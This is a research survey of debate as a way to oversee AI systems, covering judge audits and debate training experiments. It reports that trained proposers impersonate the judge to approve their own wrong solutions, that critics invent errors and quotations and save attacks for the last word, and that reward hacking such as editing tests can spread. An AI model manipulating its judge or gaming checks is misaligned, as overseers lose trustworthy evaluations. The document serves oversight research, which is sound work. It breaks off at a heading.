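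Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the article.

On text questions with nothing hidden, the comparison with the judge answering alone gave mixed results:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
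- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate, probably because it was too weak to make use of the arguments.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, also did worse.

Khan and colleagues had also found no gain in a few tests without hidden text, where the judge and the debaters were the same model.

In Kenton and colleagues' open protocols, the judge caught far more wrong answers with debate than with consultancy, where it usually accepted the consultant's answer even when it was wrong. With debate, however, the judge also rejected more right answers, and its overall accuracy was no better than with consultancy and lower on some tasks. Debate could still be the better choice for a developer who worries mainly about rewarding wrong answers.

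Neither more rounds of argument nor picking the most persuasive of four arguments made a significant difference. Kenton and colleagues called both findings mildly negative for debate as a training method. They also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage, because developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to assess a debate.

A judge may have little to gain from debaters at its own level, but it may also fail to supervise debaters far above it. According to Elasky and colleagues, *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in strength, but every game's success rate fell as the system under oversight became stronger.

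### Five pairings of debater and judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published an experiment on when debate can help a judge who sees everything. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Programs were checked against hidden tests, and puzzle answers had to match the correct grid exactly. The baseline was open consultancy.

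In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic decided whether to agree with it. The two then exchanged speeches, and the judge ruled on the solution. The same model served as proposer and critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 |
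| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain falls to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard this figure as more reliable, so the gains for the pairings that benefited range from 7 to 16 points.

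#### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues found that pairings gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique instead of trusting or summarising it.

The table compares the pairings on both conditions. The critic's scores are calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong assessments. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

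| Debaters / judge | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% → 53% |

Whether a debate helps the judge depends on whether the critic knows something the judge would have missed. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of the pairings gained nothing, so that ability alone isn't enough.

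One programming problem shows how a good critique helps the judge. The task is to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's code set the minimum total at n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Given only the code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the solution. In the debate, the critic pointed out the wrong limit. The judge then worked through a tree with three nodes, whose subtrees have sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. It found that the code would accept a smaller total and rejected the solution.

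The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. In one problem, 0 was a valid input with a correct output of 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic named this input but misstated the program's output. The judge replied with a table stating that the code treats 0 as a special case and prints 1. The code has no such special case, yet the judge accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

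The figures on checking are less reliable than the macro-F1 scores because Claude Opus read the verdicts and decided whether the judge had done its own checking, and no person reviewed a sample of these labels. Noise in the labels cannot easily explain the fall from 82% to 31%, but differences of a few points mean little.

There is also evidence that even the better judges mostly follow the critic. In a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) split the results by whether the critic was right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of the judge's work is probably rubber-stamping.

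If so, the judge's own checking doesn't protect it from a mistaken critic. The judge's score after a debate was also within about three points of the critic's on all three pairings that gained. A developer who fully trusted the critic could use its assessment without the judge.

#### Fewer wrong acceptances

In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges improved on consultancy mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, wrong acceptances fell from 16.0% of all answers to 8.7%. About 26% of the proposer's answers were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong answers in consultancy and 33% in debate. For Gemini 3 Flash, wrong acceptances fell from 18.3% of all answers to 8.3%, and for Opus 4.5 from 27.7% to 18.5%. Wrong rejections were already rare in consultancy and didn't increase in debate.

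The critic had a different effect on Opus 4.5. With no argument to read, this judge rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic's first message made it accept 33 percentage points more of the right answers and slightly more of the wrong ones. Whether a critic mainly prevents wrong acceptances therefore depends on which mistakes the judge makes without it.

#### Rebuttals added nothing

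The judges did just as well when they saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message as when they saw the full debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict either way on 94% to 99% of questions, so the messages after the first critique added little.

The shorter version is also cheaper. For the large Qwen pairing, a single critique and verdict cost about 2.1 cents per problem, compared with 3.5 cents for consultancy and 5.9 cents for the full debate, excluding the cost of the original answer. A single critique is therefore a sensible default for checking. The experiment did not involve training, so it can't show whether rebuttals would help a proposer or critic learn.

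#### A better judge needs the critic less

Elasky and colleagues repeated the Qwen code experiment with a stronger judge, with a simpler prompt, and with both. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. This sometimes led the judge to invent bugs. In one case, it claimed that a line of code would corrupt a list, although the previous line prevented that.

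| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate scores hardly change from row to row. The gain from debate shrinks because the judge gets better at assessing the answer without a critic, and in the last row the gain is small enough to be due to chance. A badly prompted judge can therefore make debate look twice as useful as it is. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

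#### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

The June update added mathematics problems for three of the pairings. With these included, debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and task. The mathematics results look less impressive when compared with the answer-alone condition.

| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
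| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate raised the gpt-oss judge's score by 6.4 points over consultancy, but the judge did just as well when it read only the answer. The consultant's defence had led it to accept wrong answers, and debate only reversed that loss. A developer deciding whether to pay for a critic should compare debate with the better of these two baselines.

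A reader commenting on the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if they are guessing. If half of the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more often, so it could score lower than debate for this reason alone.

Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the large Qwen pairing on code. Random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, a gap of about one point, while the actual gap was 14 points. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. A guessing judge can't raise this score by accepting less often. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points on the three pairings that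 gained in May, and plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points.

The same reader said this format resembles a grader with an assistant more than a debate, since the critic can agree and both debaters can win. The authors accepted that it isn't adversarial and said they want to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats. The results are therefore evidence that a second model's assessment can help a weaker judge, but they don't show what happens when the critic wins by getting the answer rejected, as in most of the theoretical protocols.

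### An audit before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. Their results and the other experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect questions from the intended use and verify their answers. Include enough questions that the proposer gets wrong, and note how common wrong answers are in practice, because the error rates on live traffic depend on it.
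2. Have the proposer answer each question once, and use these answers in every condition.
3. Ask the judge to assess each answer alone. Try at least two prompts and, if possible, a stronger judge. Record macro-F1, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.
4. Ask the critic to assess the same answers. If its macro-F1 is no higher than the judge's, debate is unlikely to help, and the developer should look for a better critic.
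5. Show the judge the critic's first message and ask for a new verdict. Compare the scores with both answer alone and open consultancy.
6. Read a sample of the verdicts to see whether the judge tested the critic's claims. Look separately at the cases where the critic was wrong, and count how often the judge followed it.
7. Add rebuttals, and keep them only if they improve the verdicts.

If the judge fails at step 6, the developer can change the prompt before giving up. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's account from the critic's. They also suggest rewarding critics for testable objections, such as an input on which the code fails. If the judge is a person, the audit needs human judges as well, because people have their own biases, such as favouring what they already believe.

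The audit can detect smaller gains when it uses more questions. Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect gains of about 3 to 5 points with nearly 1,000 programming problems, but with 120 puzzles, their estimate for the Gemini pairing ranged from 6 to 23 points.

The two conditions are a hypothesis based on five pairings, as the authors stress. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The judge and critic also came from the same company in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

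A pairing that passes the audit on one task may fail it on another. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy on mathematics, but not on code. A developer should therefore repeat the audit for each new kind of task and whenever training changes the proposer or the critic.

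## Training a model on rewards from a debate

A critic that helps the judge during an audit may stop helping once both debaters have been trained to win, so researchers need to test debate in training separately.

### Earlier attempts

In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained debaters at Anthropic on a two-answer version of QuALITY, a set of reading questions about stories that the judge can't see. The debaters won more often as training went on. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, so it isn't clear that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael count this result as a failure to show a significant gain.

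"Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy" (2024) reports a small gain in judge accuracy from training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate. The model first imitated transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, and then debated itself. At each turn, the researchers generated two versions of a speech for the same side, continued both to the end of the debate, and recorded how confident the judge was in that side's answer. They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the version that scored higher. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts. The debaters' rewards did not depend on which answer was correct.

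The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which became more persuasive but did not make the judge any more accurate. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they may have learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

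Rebuttals seem to have added little. Two consultants who never saw each other's arguments helped the judge almost as much as a debate did, and one-round debates did as well as two-round debates.

Both experiments assigned the debaters their sides and measured the accuracy of the judge. Neither tested whether a model's own first answers improve.

### The procedure

Kenton and colleagues reported such a test from Google DeepMind in August 2026. Their procedure has seven steps.

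1. Collect tasks. The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems, half for training and half for validation. The reference answers played no part in the debaters' rewards and served only to measure the results.
2. Choose a model to train and a weaker judge, and leave the judge unchanged throughout. The trained model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.
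3. Write one prompt for the proposer and another for the critic. The same model plays both roles.
4. Run the debate. The proposer writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic writes a critique of it. Both reason privately first, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.
5. Ask the judge eight times whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.
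6. Deduct a penalty if the critique is too long.
7. Update the model on one turn of the debate, and repeat with more problems.

A single vote would give the proposer a reward of either 0 or 1. With eight votes, the reward distinguishes an answer that the judge nearly always accepts from one that it accepts half the time.

The choice of judge is worth testing before training starts, because debate improved the reward labels for only three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes another check, which screens a judge for the known flaws that a model would learn to exploit.

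Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other sources of reward. In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution with no critique, as in ordinary RLAIF. The other was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewarded the proposer whenever its final answer matched the reference answer. This gives a rough upper bound on what a judge could achieve.

#### Which turn to train

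The developer trains the model on only one randomly chosen turn per debate. They generate everything before that turn once, then sample several versions of the turn. Each version gets its own continuation and verdict.

If the chosen turn is the critique, the proposer writes one solution and the critic writes several critiques of it. The training algorithm then reinforces the critiques that take the most votes from the proposer. If the chosen turn is the solution, the proposer writes several solutions and each receives one critique. About half of each batch therefore trains the proposer and half trains the critic. In debates with a rebuttal, the rebuttal can also be the chosen turn, and its reward is also r.

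Training can become unstable when two players learn at once. To prevent this, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

They also limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and the penalty grew in proportion to the number of words over it. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or to private reasoning. A debater that failed to produce its private reasoning in the required format got a reward of −1 whatever the verdict.

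#### What to log

Because judge hacking also raises the reward, Kenton and colleagues tracked the proposer's accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. The researchers counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

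Like macro-F1, the MCC gives a low score to a judge who accepts nearly everything. In the invented figures below, the proposer gives 100 answers at each stage, and 70 of them are right.

| Stage | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Late | 68 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |

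The reward has risen by more than half although the answers are no better, and only the MCC reveals the problem.

Accuracy and MCC both require known answers, so a developer training on tasks without an answer key needs a separate labelled set for monitoring. For tasks with no clear right answer, Kenton and colleagues suggest in their blog post that a stronger judge, not used in training, could replace the ground truth.

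A steady win rate is also hard to interpret, since both debaters may be improving or both may have stopped. To tell which, the researchers matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic kept improving against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers found no clear cycles, in which each debater keeps switching strategies to counter the other. This is mildly reassuring, because learning theory does not guarantee that the debaters' strategies will stabilize.

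It also helps to log the length of the critiques and the judge's responses, how often the critic concedes, and a sample of full transcripts. In this experiment, each showed something that the scores alone did not.

### The results

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak from 72.63% with the judge alone to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 percentage points. True answers raised it to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 points. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers.

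The figures for the judge alone come from three training runs and those for debate from four, but those for true answers come from only one. If the real peak for true answers were 75.9%, the lower end of the published interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

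The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for the many training steps that followed, and the judge's MCC took much longer to decline.

A developer with an answer key can keep the most accurate version of the model and discard the later ones. The table reports accuracy at each run's peak, which Kenton and colleagues found using the reference answers. Without an answer key, the developer sees only the rising reward, which looks like a reason to continue training. Stopping too late then lowers accuracy a lot with the judge alone and only a little with debate. This matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because a developer who can't locate the baseline's peak will get its 72.6% only by luck.

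The protection appears only as training continues, so experiments that use best-of-N selection in place of training could miss it.

### How the proposer hacked the judge

With no critic, the proposer learned to write remarks approving its own solution in the voice of the judge or the absent opponent. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. The proposer also relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

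In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters to a secretary during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and puts each on top of a pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon?

The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive during the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the combinations gives 704. The proposer also wrote imagined comments into its solution, in which the critic could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge retraced the argument and accepted 128.

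The proposer did not develop this impersonation in debates, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. A good critique could be very short. In one debate about finding the smallest value of a product, the proposer's answer required a sum to equal about 3.62. The critic replied in a few sentences that no positive numbers that meet the conditions have that sum. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

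The critic also attacked correct solutions. In another problem, the proposer found both values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and separately ruled out the case where the first term is zero. The critic claimed that treating this case separately contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge redid the algebra and dismissed the objection. Quibbles about a problem's wording, such as whether numbers had to be real, occasionally won the critic a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

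Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate keeps the judge reliable. They suggest debate reaches a higher peak because the proposer spends longer learning mathematics before persuasion becomes the easier way to gain reward.

Persuasion also seems to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data with rewards based on true answers, the reward rose quickly on the training problems but much less on the validation problems. When the reward came from the judge alone, the gap between training and validation grew only slightly. Unlike a mathematical technique, a trick that fools a judge may work on almost any problem. Even a few tasks on which the judge can be fooled could therefore teach a model to use such tricks everywhere.

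### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. With this judge, hacking was fastest when the proposer was alone, slower with a critic, and slowest when the proposer could also give a rebuttal. Validation accuracy was lowest with the proposer alone, higher with a critic, and highest with the rebuttal.

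With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weak judge nearly matched accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. The weak judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast MCC falls may matter more for maintaining accuracy than where it starts, although a less reliable judge also slows learning.

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help, as in the audit by Elasky and colleagues. A developer can therefore start without rebuttals and add one if the judge's MCC falls quickly.

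The transcripts from the weak judge are less encouraging than the scores. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. Its valid points were usually about copying mistakes. The judge was easy to sway. The proposer's rebuttals copied the critic's style, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution.

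### Rewards override prompts

The default prompt told the critic to be an honest broker that confirms correct solutions and reports only errors that change the answer. But the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A second prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution, and training led to the same behaviour with both prompts.

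In another set of runs, the prompt told the proposer to hide an error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first the proposer mostly complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, apparently because the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

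Rewards from the judge alone, without a critic, were enough to train the proposer to ignore the instruction. Debate's advantage was again that accuracy held up better afterwards. With the weakened judge and no critic, reward hacking set in more slowly than usual, probably because the proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions.

In one version with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to push the judge toward the wrong verdict. This critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as with a normal critic.

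Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that follows a bad instruction in its prompt has no reason to resist training, but a goal learned in earlier training might be much harder to remove.

### When the critic takes over

The preliminary experiments had no word limits. Critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, the proposer's reward no longer distinguishes between them.

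The critic also has the advantage of moving second, because it can tailor its objection to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that withstands any objection. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this, since it forces the proposer to make an overwhelming case. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. But many critiques fell short of that ideal and simply demanded, in capitals, that the judge reject a supposedly catastrophic error.

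Word limits restrained the critic. Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates. The limits may also stop the critic from properly explaining a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

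Several other changes failed to reduce hacking:

- The judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.
- The proposer wrote its solution in short numbered steps to make checking easier. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics.
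- The judge could declare a draw. Debates with this option did no better than the baseline.
- A fixed model served as the critic. This also did no better than the baseline.

The last result, though preliminary, suggests that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The proposer can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed critic, just as it exploits those of a fixed judge.

### Costs and limitations

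Debate needs more training steps than the baseline to reach peak performance, because the learning rate is lower and only half of each batch is used to improve the solutions. Each step also involves generating and judging critiques. When one model writes both the solutions and the critiques, learning one task may interfere with learning the other. Using two models would avoid this but double the memory needed for weights. The training software also becomes more complicated.

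Accuracy with debate also levelled off below the accuracy with true answers, possibly because the critic found it hard to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the reference answers to determine its rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too reluctant to change its verdict.

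The scoring rule may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Finding an error therefore might not settle the debate, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem. In the theoretical protocols, by contrast, one false step is enough to defeat the proposer. Rewarding correct final answers also lets a model earn full reward for bad reasoning, though training on true answers has the same problem.

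The largest uncertainty is whether the results carry over to tasks without clear answers, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research. Developers need debate most for these tasks, since they can use an answer key when they have one. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one when no calculation can settle the matter. The judge and the trained model also had similar designs and training data, so the experiment is more like one generation of AI supervising the next than people supervising a system far more capable than they are.

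### Why this might improve alignment

Kenton and colleagues expect the main alignment benefit to be indirect. If a judge often rewards a coding model for editing the tests that check its work, the model may learn to pursue its goal by whatever means work, even on tasks that don't involve tests. Their paper cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed reward hacking leading to broader misalignment of this kind.

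In a debate, the critic gains by telling the judge about the edited tests. If the judge then withholds the reward, training doesn't reinforce the cheating, so there is less bad behaviour to generalise. Kenton and colleagues consider this use of debate more important than using it to train models on tasks designed to teach honesty. They also suspect that a model under enough training pressure will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it.

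The experiment supports only the first part of this argument. Debate reduced the number of wrong answers that earned high rewards, but the researchers did not test whether the resulting models behaved better on other tasks.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A critic that trains alongside the proposer might learn to spot the cleverer cheating too, which a fixed judge can't do. But the critic has to keep up with the proposer, and in the mathematics runs it seems to have stopped improving first.

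## How debate training fails and how to detect it

In Google DeepMind's runs, the critic had too much influence on the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Other teams have seen the same problem with other models, and have also seen the opposite problem, where training the critic changes nothing. Researchers can't tell which is happening from the reward curve alone.

### A critic that condemns everything

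Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to debate the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version of their debate, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds. In the long version, the proposer then replies and the critic speaks once more. For comparison, they also trained the proposer in two other ways, on the judge's verdicts without a critic and on the true answers.

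The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. Both versions of debate did better than the judge alone and worse than true answers, as the team expected. But in the long version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language.

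The critic also learned to save its attack for its last speech. It agreed in its first speech that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to answer, and then declared the solution wrong when the proposer had no turn left to reply.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, don't penalise it for false objections, and always let it speak last. The same behaviour appeared, more slowly, when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

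#### The advantage of speaking last

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) measured the advantage of speaking last without training any models. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings by far more than chance would explain. Because these questions have no agreed answers, the experiment shows that speaking last is persuasive but not how much it reduces the judge's accuracy.

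One remedy is for both debaters to write their speeches at the same time, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Neither sees the other's speech from the current round, and the researchers can swap the order in which the judge reads them. A critic has to see a solution before criticising it, so Wells and colleagues suggest having the debaters write only their final statements simultaneously. The critic could still save its objection for that statement, but a ban on new points in closing speeches would help. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule against new evidence in rebuttals.

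Wells and colleagues also propose penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But somebody has to decide whether the proposer has shown it, and a judge that falls for the critique may not recognise a good reply. The team doesn't know whether such fixes would produce a sound protocol or only expose subtler failures.

#### Why the solutions still improved

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct solutions. The training algorithm ran eight debates on each problem and compared each proposer's reward with the average for that problem, so only differences in reward between solutions to the same problem affected training.

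Suppose half of the solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so a right solution earns 0.30 more reward than the average solution. Later, the critic's attacks cut these rates to 20% and 5%, and the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 57.5%. Training still favours right solutions, but they now earn only 0.075 more than the average, a quarter of the earlier difference. That difference would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

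Wells and colleagues therefore count the run as partly successful, since a developer would deploy only the proposer. They are cautious about the result because each curve comes from a single random seed and they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only baseline's. They estimate that 100 training steps cost about $250, so more seeds would be affordable.

Kenton and colleagues also object that some of the improvement may have come from Qwen3-30B learning to work within a 768-token limit on its reasoning. The model could already solve most of MATH, so they think Wells and colleagues set the limit to weaken it.

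#### People fall for rhetoric too

Replacing the AI judge with a person would not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, making them longer, adding jargon, exploiting first impressions or introducing logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

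The uncertainty is large (2.9 to 14.2 points), and the study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges. This makes the result less typical of ordinary debates but more relevant to training, which selects for arguments that sway a judge too.

### A critic that gains nothing from training

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, examines whether the critic needs to improve. The researchers used best-of-N selection as a low-compute substitute for training, which let them strengthen each debater separately.

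1. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge read each solution with each critique and gave a probability that the solution was right.
3. To strengthen the critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered this probability most.
4. To strengthen the proposer, they gave more weight to the solutions that kept the highest probability after criticism.
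5. They calculated how often the selected solution was actually right.

Best-of-n selects the solution of rank r, where 1 is the worst and 50 is the best, with probability (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. It therefore selects the top solution 2% of the time when n is 1 and about 18% of the time when n is 10.

With 20 rebuttals to every critique, one problem took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 problems across programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters with its reasoning switched off. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered with a single word.

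On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the acceptance rate but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on both programming and proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, where debate also did better than giving the proposer a similar number of extra tokens to think with.

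The Lean proofs were an exception. The rebuttal made the judge accept more of them but lowered accuracy, so giving the proposer the last word can cause the opposite of the problem that Wells and colleagues found. For these proofs, extra thinking was a better use of tokens.

Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three kinds of task, but the effect varied between individual programming problems. On five of the ten, stronger selection helped because it favoured critiques that included a worked example of the program failing. On another, even the best of ten critiques included no such example, and stronger selection made the result worse.

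#### A correct verdict from a wrong calculation

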